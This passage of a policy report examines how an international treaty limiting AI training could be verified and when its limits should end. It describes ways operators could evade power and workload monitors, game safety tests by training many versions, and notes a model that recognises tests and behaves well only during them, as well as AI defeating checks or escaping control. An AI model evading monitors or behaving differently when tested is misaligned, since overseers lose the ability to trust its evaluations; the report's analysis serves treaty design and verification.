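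This would not account for the chips that companies have already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred centres like the declared one. Scott Alexander estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of chips, but the remainder would still fill thirty such centres.

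Satellites could help inspectors to find data centres. A centre with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. The chips would fit in about 2,000 square metres, whereas large cooling towers usually stand beside much bigger buildings. Smaller sites stand out less, because 1,000 chips can be cooled with the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. These findings apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

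Electricity records could narrow the search, but a steady 10-megawatt load might also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Foreign inspectors would have to get the records from utilities that the inspected government might control.

People may be the best source of evidence about a hidden site. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the workers who built and maintained the data centres. If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%, compared with 18% if 20 people know. Real conspirators' decisions to report would not be independent, since a government would choose loyal people and watch them. AI could also do more of the work, leaving fewer people who might talk.

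A treaty could make violations more likely to be detected by giving staff regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymous ways to report, and financial rewards. Inspectors could also interview employees and look for contradictions in their accounts. National intelligence agencies can search for violations without the other country's permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies.

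### What are the chips doing?

Inspectors at the declared site could attach sensors to the power supply. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained AI models, ran finished models or did unrelated work. Training includes a step that updates the model's weights, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the power draw. Their classifier identified the type of work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

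The researchers then disguised training in four ways. An improved classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, although it had not been trained on the one being tested. It detected the fourth only 48–88% of the time, until the researchers added a rule for detecting the weight update, which raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. A 50% slowdown would double the time the invented centre needed to reach the ceiling, from 29 days to 58.

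Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different method on the same type of chip. Kimpson recorded the chip's supply current during permitted work and used a monitor to flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching a program to recognise training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

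About 2.7 false alarms a day is impressive for one chip, but 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce about 27,000. The estimate rests on a single alarm, so the true rate could be very different. Inspectors would still need to combine readings from many chips before investigating. They would also have to record every kind of permitted work over several days, because recordings from one day matched other days poorly.

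The more serious problem is that the monitor can fail without raising an alarm. If the operator managed to include forbidden training in the original recording, the monitor could later classify that training as normal. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves.

Inspectors need to establish the size of training runs as well as recognise them, because the country has promised to limit their size rather than stop training. In a centre that mostly serves customers, the share of time spent on training limits how large any run could be. If sensors showed that training took up at most 5% of the chips' running time in a year, and the chips ran at 40% of capacity, all the training together would total at most about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so no run confined to that centre and that year could have broken the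 ceiling. A research centre that trained models all day would need much more detailed accounting.

Inspectors might hope to measure the total amount of computation from the electricity bill, but the same energy can pay for very different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much a cheat could hide. Leaving aside uncertainty about idle power and cooling, the energy available allows hidden work of up to

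h × (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) / r<sub>hidden</sub>

as a share of the machine's capacity. Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r<sub>high</sub> and r<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy that one declared operation might plausibly need, and r<sub>hidden</sub> is the energy that one hidden operation needs. Suppose the declared work uses half the machine, its operations cost between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, and hidden operations cost 0.5. The answer is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5, or half the machine's capacity. Inspectors would see a normal electricity bill while the other half of the machine trained a forbidden model.

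On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that a cheat could hide computation equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity if inspectors saw only the power readings. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other strict conditions, the most a cheat could hide was 5.9%. If these percentages applied to the invented centre, it could secretly reach its ceiling in about four weeks in the first case and a little over six months in the second. Power readings are therefore much more useful when combined with other evidence.

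A data centre's total power draw may also reveal a large training run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, looks for the run's regular rhythm among smaller jobs. This method would need far fewer sensors than monitoring each chip, but the researchers have tested it only in simulation.

### Watching the network and asking the chips

Conventional training requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, while a small group of chips can answer a customer's question. Scher and Thiergart therefore discuss limiting the speed of the connections between chips. At 25 gigabits a second, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, sending one full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters would take about 64 seconds at two bytes per parameter. Training that sent updates after every step would be extremely slow. Newer training methods, however,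 exchange updates much less often, so a speed limit would hinder a forbidden training run but not reliably prevent it.

Inspectors could also copy a random sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with what the declared work should produce. Recording devices would be easiest to add at the edge of a group of servers, but there they would miss much of the traffic inside. Capturing all of it would require new hardware, because manufacturers build some connections into the same package as the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record fingerprints of everything that enters and leaves a cluster. These records would give inspectors evidence of what the cluster did, but inspectors would still have to decide whether the treaty allowed it.

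In principle, inspectors could use records made on the chips themselves. Some chips already have secure boot, which is meant to let them start only with approved system software. That software could sign a record of every job, so that inspectors would know which code and data had produced a model. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually provide the most precise evidence, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's related security features.

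Some of these flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each side would also have to trust chips that its rival might have designed. Separate sensors avoid part of this problem because the two countries could design them together, keep them simple and take apart random samples.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The country could keep a log of what its chips did, and inspectors could repeat some of the work to see whether they got the same result. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a version of this for training runs. The developer divides a run into segments and records the model's weights at the start and end of each, along with the data used in between. It then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of these records, so that it cannot change them unnoticed. A random number drawn after publication determines which segments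 the verifier will repeat. The verifier starts from the weights saved at the beginning of a segment, trains on the same data, and checks whether the resulting weights are nearly the same as those saved at the end.

Suppose the log for one month has 100 segments, and ten are false because the chips were really training a forbidden model. If inspectors choose five segments at random, the chance that they miss every false one is

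(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 0.58

They therefore catch at least one with probability 42%. Checking 20 segments raises this to 90%.

Small samples are more likely to catch cheating when inspectors repeat them. A country using a tenth of the centre for a forbidden run would need more than nine months to reach the ceiling. If inspectors checked five segments a month, they would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one false segment in nine months. If only one segment in 100 were false, a monthly check of 20 would have about a 20% chance of finding one, but inspectors could repeat it over the almost eight years the country would need to reach the ceiling.

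The chance of detection needed to deter a country from cheating depends on what it could gain and on the penalty if it is caught. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses a standard rule that cheating is worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below gain / (gain + penalty). If that chance is 42%, the penalty must be about 1.4 times the gain to deter cheating. If it is 90%, a penalty one-ninth of the gain is enough.

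These calculations assume that a false segment always fails the test. A developer might be able to forge records that pass for training it never did, so inspectors would need additional tests for forgery. More importantly, re-running can check only the work that was logged. The country could log its customers' work honestly and leave out the forbidden run. Inspectors would need power or network readings to show that the logged work accounted for nearly everything the chips had done.

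Repeating 5% of the centre's work would take about 500 chips of the same speed running continuously, and repeating 20% would take 2,000. The logs would also contain model weights and training code. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting these in a jointly guarded cluster, where the inspectors would supply and run the computers and the inspected country would control everything that left the building. Only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", would be released, which would protect secrets much as restricted sampling does at chemical plants under managed access.

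If the tests found something odd, an AI auditor could examine the code in detail. Its operators could then erase its memory, which is impossible with a human expert. This may be the best way to inspect thoroughly while preserving secrecy, but both countries would have to trust the auditor, and a rival might try to manipulate it.

A treaty might also restrict training data, for example by banning the use of dangerous biological data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes certificates that let a verifier check whether a particular sample was used to train a model. The strongest version gives the verifier both the training data and the finished model. With only the model, the verifier could catch a developer that had used undeclared data, but not one that falsely claimed to have left something out. Certificates could support a ban on specific material, but they would not show how much computation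 a training run had used.

### What is ready, and what each method would expose

In one relevant trial, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on AI, using security features in chips. This is encouraging evidence that an outside body can test AI without seeing everything. But the participants were cooperating, and a treaty would need equipment that still worked when a government was determined to defeat it.

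Nobody has deployed most of these methods on a large scale. The times below are rough estimates of how long a first deployment would take if both governments cooperated and treated it as urgent.

| Method | Status | Secrets at risk | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images** | In use | Few | Immediate |
| **Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence** | In use for other treaties | Whatever staff know | Months |
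| **Chip counts and seals** | In use for nuclear material, adaptable to chips | Size and layout of the centre | Months |
| **Tracking chips from the factory** | Proposed; company sales records exist | Customers and locations | Months for new chips, longer for old ones |
| **Power sensors** | Laboratory prototype | Possibly model designs | One to three years |
| **Re-running logged work** | Research prototype | Weights, code and data, unless a secure cluster protects them | One to three years |
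| **Data certificates** | Research prototype | Training data, in the strongest version | One to three years |
| **Network limits and recorders** | Mostly proposed | Data passing between chips | One to three years for simple versions, longer for full coverage |
| **Reports from the chips themselves** | Basic features exist but are not secure enough | Potentially everything the chip does | Several years, perhaps a new generation of chips |

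Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used measurements like those from power sensors to work out the design of AI models. A sensor precise enough to recognise forbidden training might therefore also be useful to a spy. Engineers could reduce this danger by preventing the sensor from transmitting anything beyond an agreed result.

Research on monitoring has received little funding for the size of the task. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for work on tamper-resistant devices that monitor AI chips, and they expected another $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. The 2024 grants equal about a twentieth of the chemical weapons inspectorate's annual budget. More research is worth funding even if no treaty is close, since Gan finds that cheaper monitoring could make a pause last longer.

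If a treaty came before the monitoring technology was ready, the parties could start with seals, staff interviews and a chip register, then add sensors as engineers finished them. They could also switch off chips whose work inspectors could not verify, as in MIRI's draft. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because operators can cut the power to all the chips in a declared centre. A shutdown would be easy to check but expensive, since customers would lose the use of the chips.

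### Training spread over many small sites

Even perfect monitoring of the declared centre would not reveal a training run spread over many small sites. Parshall studies groups of 16 chips, the largest that MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored facilities. Each group would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. A group with its own electricity meter would be fairly easy to notice because it would use a lot of power day and night, but one inside a larger business would be much harder to find. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide such a group.

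BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, has found loads of this size by comparing the power entering local lines with the power that customers' meters recorded. This helped reduce electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each illegal site used 20–40 kilowatts.

If electricity data could not reveal the hidden chips, inspectors could visit possible sites at random. The table shows how many visits they would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one group of these chips within two years. The first row extends Parshall's method to the ceiling in MIRI's draft.

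| Forbidden run (FLOP) | Hidden groups of 16 chips | Visits needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| **10<sup>24</sup>** | 2 | 91,000 |
| **10<sup>25</sup>** | 13 | 24,000 |
| **10<sup>26</sup>** | 131 | 2,600 |
| **10<sup>27</sup>** | 1,313 | 270 |

A higher ceiling is much easier to enforce through random visits, because a cheat needs more sites to break it and inspectors need to find only one. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Random visits would require almost as many at the invented country's ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and three times as many at MIRI's ceiling.

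These figures assume that inspectors always recognise hidden chips when they visit the right building. Parshall also assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity data. That assumption is reasonable for a government looking for a rogue company on its own territory, but much less reasonable for American inspectors looking for a secret Chinese government project, or Chinese inspectors looking for an American one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the compute needed for dangerous training falls.

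### Improvements that need little compute

A training ceiling also does little to limit improvements to a finished model. Developers can train it further on a particular skill, connect it to better tools, or give it more time to reason. The invented centre could perform 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training, the most that MIRI's draft would allow on an older model, in about seven hours. That is less than 0.1% of its annual capacity, far below the 5.9% that could go undetected under the best power accounting Kimpson and colleagues tested. Sensors that recognised training might detect it, but not if the developer used a few dozen undeclared chips instead.

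Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. This protects ordinary users from intrusive monitoring, but a dangerous model might need far fewer chips to run than to train. A treaty would therefore need to protect the weights of powerful models, and perhaps retest the models after important changes.

Research on better algorithms is even harder to monitor, as MIRI concedes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on such research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready to use, and Scher warns that others may be undesirable. Large experiments would leave evidence on monitored chips, but small ones might not.

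Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to design checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat. The parties would therefore do better to install and test their monitoring equipment before either side has such a system.

### AI agents built to obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments design their AI agents to follow instructions except when doing so would break a particular treaty. If the United States and China agreed not to attack each other's power grids, for example, an American military agent would refuse an order to shut down a Chinese power station. Each government could then worry less about how the other was using its agents, and might not need to monitor them as intrusively.

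The idea is attractive for rules about what AI does, but much less useful for a limit on training. An agent that obeyed the treaty might refuse to help with a forbidden run, but human engineers could still start one, perhaps with the help of an older model. Agents would also need to interpret vague treaty language consistently, and a government might give false information about the agents' tasks to the agents themselves.

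The other country would also need proof that the agents in use were the treaty-following ones, because a government could show inspectors an obedient model and secretly run a different one. Inspectors would have to verify which model was running on which chips, and nobody can yet do this reliably when a government is determined to deceive them.

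## The goal of safe and beneficial development, and when limits would end

Inspectors can check whether a country has kept to a limit on AI training, but governments must first agree on the limit's purpose and when it should end. Proposals usually describe the goal as AI that is safe, beneficial or good for future generations. These aims conflict most sharply over delay, because a long halt may protect people who are not yet born while leaving people who are ill now worse off. Few proposals explain in detail what conditions would allow the limits to end.

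### What a stated goal does in a treaty

A treaty's goal usually appears in its preamble, which seldom creates duties of its own. The preamble still matters because lawyers use it to identify the treaty's "object and purpose", a phrase that recurs throughout the United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States never ratified that convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

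Governments must interpret a treaty's words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a company trains ten models just below the cap and merges them into one. Other parties could argue that the ten runs count as one if the treaty's purpose is to prevent superintelligence, but the company's government would have a better defence if the purpose is to spread the benefits of AI. The purpose also helps to settle differences between language versions, which could matter for a treaty in English and Chinese, especially now that the American government uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

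A state also cannot make a reservation that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. An exemption for military data centres would probably fail this test in a treaty against superintelligence, but it might survive in a treaty on fair access to civilian AI. A similar rule restricts side deals. If the United States and China were among a dozen parties to a treaty with a compute cap, they could not lawfully release each other from it where that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

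Finally, the treaty's purpose helps show which violations are serious. A material breach can entitle the other parties to suspend a treaty, and the Vienna Convention defines it as a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. A secret training run far above the cap would qualify, while a chip inventory that arrived a week late probably would not. A vague goal may make a treaty easier to sign, but it gives more excuses to a government that breaks the rules.

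### Four versions of the goal

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is a resolution on non-military AI. Its main aim is to speed up sustainable development, and it calls for safety standards that "promote, not hinder" fair access to AI's benefits. It lists risks including discrimination, accidents and malicious use. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, which was possible partly because it did not call on any country to give up a powerful model.

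Later that year, world leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), which defines future generations as all those that "do not yet exist". They promised to harness the benefits of new technologies and reduce the risks. The declaration gives no guidance on what to do when these aims conflict. Like the resolution, it is soft law.

MIRI puts survival first. The preamble to its earlier draft treaty expresses alarm that superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people", and mentions keeping access to AI's benefits only as a secondary aim.

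In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement and 5% support for the status quo.

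The statement is unusual because it sets conditions for lifting the ban, but neither condition is precise enough for a treaty. It leaves open how many scientists must agree, and whether "public" means Americans or everyone. A government that controls its country's press and polling could also report any level of public support it liked.

To see how the four goals differ, suppose a company could train a model that would probably speed up cancer research, but experts estimate a 5% chance that it would escape human control.

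| Text | What its goal suggests |
|---|---|
| **UN resolution** | Add safeguards and share the benefits widely |
| **Declaration on Future Generations** | Unclear, since future people would inherit both the cures and the danger |
| **MIRI's preamble** | Do not build it |
| **Statement on Superintelligence** | If it would be superintelligent, wait for scientific consensus and public support |

### What delay would cost, and for whom

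Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case against a long delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The paper counts only the interests of people already alive.

In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

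Waiting may be better than either launching now or never launching, because safety research can reduce the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = ln[p(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)] / r

Here p is the initial chance of catastrophe and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are m<sub>0</sub> (1/40) and m<sub>1</sub> (1/1,400). Suppose p is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so r is about 0.105. The best delay is then about eight months. Waiting a year would at first cut the risk by two percentage points, but about the same share of living people would die of ordinary causes during that year. If p is 50%, the best delay is about nine years.

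The best delay is much longer if the goal is to maximise humanity's chance of surviving to have a long future. Ordinary deaths then no longer count against waiting, but other disasters that could end humanity do. If those have a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the same method gives a delay of 29 years, which brings the risk from AI below 1%, compared with almost 19% after the eight-month delay. About half of the people alive at the start would have died by then. Both calculations make the same assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research progresses, but they differ in whose interests count.

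In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations and argues that most people would not accept even a small risk of extinction in return for a thousand-year life. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader predicted that people would quote Bostrom's paper as a general argument for speed. Someone replied in defence of studying the interests of existing people as one part of a more complex moral view.

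Häggström is right that a few companies should not take this risk for everyone. But a long halt would also seriously harm people who had not agreed to it. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. About 310 million people would die during a five-year pause. Superintelligence could not save all of them, since some would die in accidents and new treatments take time to test and distribute, but saving even a small fraction would mean saving millions of people.

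A treaty could reduce the harm from a halt by protecting medical uses of AI. MIRI's draft allows exemptions for medicine, and Plan A would allow expert-level models to stay in use during its pause. In Bostrom's models, it makes sense to wait longer for superintelligence if medicine is already improving without it. Better medicine is therefore one of the few things that should appeal both to people who want a halt and to people who fear the harm it would do.

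Bostrom's more detailed models favour moving quickly until very capable AI exists, then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. Researchers could learn the most at that stage because they would have the actual system to study. This is a good argument for a late pause if companies can control the system while they study it. If the system might escape during training or testing, the pause would come too late.

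Bostrom also warns that a temporary halt could become permanent. Each time the date for resuming approached, officials who were neither old nor ill might prefer to wait a little longer. A 30-year delay would do future generations little harm, but a permanent ban could deprive all of them of the benefits of AI.

### Who could speak for future people

The Declaration on Future Generations mentions a proposal for a UN special envoy to represent future generations. Weeks after leaders adopted the declaration, a senior official said the appointment would come soon. According to the UN's progress page on the proposal, *Paragraph 32(a)*, officials have prepared the envoy's terms of reference and a budget. But *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that in June 2025 the UN's budget committee declined to fund the post, and that the appointment is on hold. Governments will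 review the declaration in 2028.

The United Nations University's *How guardian future generations can transform global policymaking* cites Wales, Hungary and Finland as countries with official "guardians" of future generations. The Welsh commissioner can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot overrule those bodies.

An AI treaty could create a similar post, with an advocate for future people who has access to the safety evidence and publishes an opinion before each vote on the limits. The job should include warning against an unnecessary permanent ban as well as a reckless launch. A veto over loosening the limits would be less realistic, because the United States and China would be unlikely to accept it. It would also give one official too much power, since future people could never correct or dismiss their representative. Patients and older people, who can speak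 for themselves, should also have a formal chance to argue for ending the limits earlier.

### Treaties without a finish line

Meeting a relaxation condition loosens a treaty's limits, for instance by raising a compute cap, while meeting a termination condition ends the treaty. Finke surveyed eight arms-control and environmental agreements, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one, and found that none defined when its task would be complete. The naval limits of 1922, for example, ended because Japan gave notice, without anyone having to decide whether the danger of an arms race had passed.

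This is less of a problem for germ weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. But most people who want to limit AI also expect to lift the limits one day. The preamble to MIRI's earlier draft opposes superintelligence "under present conditions", yet the treaty would last indefinitely and has no test for when those conditions have changed. A majority of its executive council could raise the training limits, but the draft does not explain what evidence should persuade them. Finke notes that MIRI suggests some conditions in the later version, including a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work.

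If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention's rules apply. All the parties can agree to end the treaty, but one party can leave on its own only if the negotiators intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee and that radically changes their remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be a non-party gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. But if the negotiators had discussed this danger, a government might struggle to argue that nobody had foreseen it.

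### What could trigger a relaxation

Finke judges possible conditions by four tests:

- accuracy, meaning whether a condition tracks the real danger even when people try to manipulate it;
- verifiability, meaning whether everyone can tell when it has been met;
- sovereignty, meaning how much freedom it leaves each government;
- precedent, meaning whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

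Finke gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least. These are Finke's ratings:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A fixed period ends** | Low | High | Medium | High |
| **A party withdraws over extraordinary events** | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| **AI causes no serious incidents** | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| **Countries create a joint AI project** | Medium | High | Low | Low |
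| **Safety research and other preparations succeed** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Setting a fixed period for the limits is simple, but companies that expected them to expire would prepare for that date. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow 1,024-fold in five years. Lifting a cap all at once could therefore start a much faster race than the one the treaty had stopped. Finke sensibly prefers raising the cap in gradual steps.

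Ending the limits by expert consensus would tie them more closely to the danger. A council of scientists could compare the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limits. But governments might disagree with the council about how to weigh extinction against unemployment or other harms, and would be reluctant to let it decide for them. They would also have a strong incentive to appoint experts who shared their views.

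The parties could instead agree to keep the limits until researchers solve particular safety problems. One possible condition is a mathematical proof that an AI system cannot do certain harmful things. Many researchers consider such proofs unrealistic for powerful AI, so requiring them could amount to a permanent ban. Another possible condition is a full explanation of how a model produces its answers.

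A period without serious incidents would be weaker evidence, because the limits would have kept the most dangerous systems from existing. A government that wanted to keep the limits could also stage an incident. If the treaty required a particular country to join an international project before the limits could end, that country could keep them in force by refusing.

### How a company or government could game a safety test

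Suppose a treaty would raise its cap from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP once a company had built a highly capable model that passed ten safety tests in a row. Bostrom makes the simple assumption that a model's chance of failing each such test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A model with a 1% risk would then have a 90% chance of passing all ten, compared with only 11% (0.8<sup>10</sup>) for a model with a 20% risk, so the condition looks reasonably strict.

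Now suppose the company trains ten versions of the riskier model and needs only one to pass. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes all ten tests is

1 − (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 68%

The company could also train its models on questions like those in the tests. If this halved the chance of failing each test without making the models any safer, each version would have a 35% chance of passing all ten. With ten versions, the company would be almost certain to have at least one that passed.

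Governments could cheat as well. The leading country might leak the questions to its own companies to resume development sooner. A country that was behind might keep demanding new tests while it caught up. To make this harder, inspectors could register every version before testing, count every failure, and draw questions from a secret pool that neither country controlled. Negotiators could also set a deadline for objections. None of these precautions would catch a model that recognised a test and behaved well only during it.

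Even tests carried out honestly can mislead. Finke describes a test of a system designed to stop an AI model from giving harmful answers. People spent about 3,000 hours attacking it, and none of them defeated it in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty should therefore require public challenges as well as official tests, and raise the cap in small steps.

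### Finke's five-year plan and the four-month exit

Nobody yet knows how to write an accurate condition, so Finke recommends starting the limits immediately and writing the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the treaty for two more years or let it end.

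The plan is modeled on the ozone negotiations, in which governments first agreed to study the problem and chose binding limits two years later. Finke puts the limits before the study because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. Five years of research under the limits would also show how well safety work progresses without larger models.

An expiry date would be a weak point if the parties disagreed, because a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the treaty to expire. If the limits instead continued until everyone agreed to lift them, a government that wanted a permanent ban could block any change. Automatic two-year renewals would probably be better, as long as each party could still withdraw.

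Finke would let parties withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The main concern is that a non-party that was far behind might obtain enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. Building a data centre to house them could take as little as four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free to exceed the limit by the time the non-party was ready to train. If no non-party could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

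Four months' notice is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites. It is reasonable when a state leaves in response to a non-party, but too short if the United States or China wants to leave for another reason, because the other parties would have little time to change its mind or prepare for a new race. The treaty could allow four months' notice when inspectors confirm that a non-party is close to the limit, and require a year in other cases.
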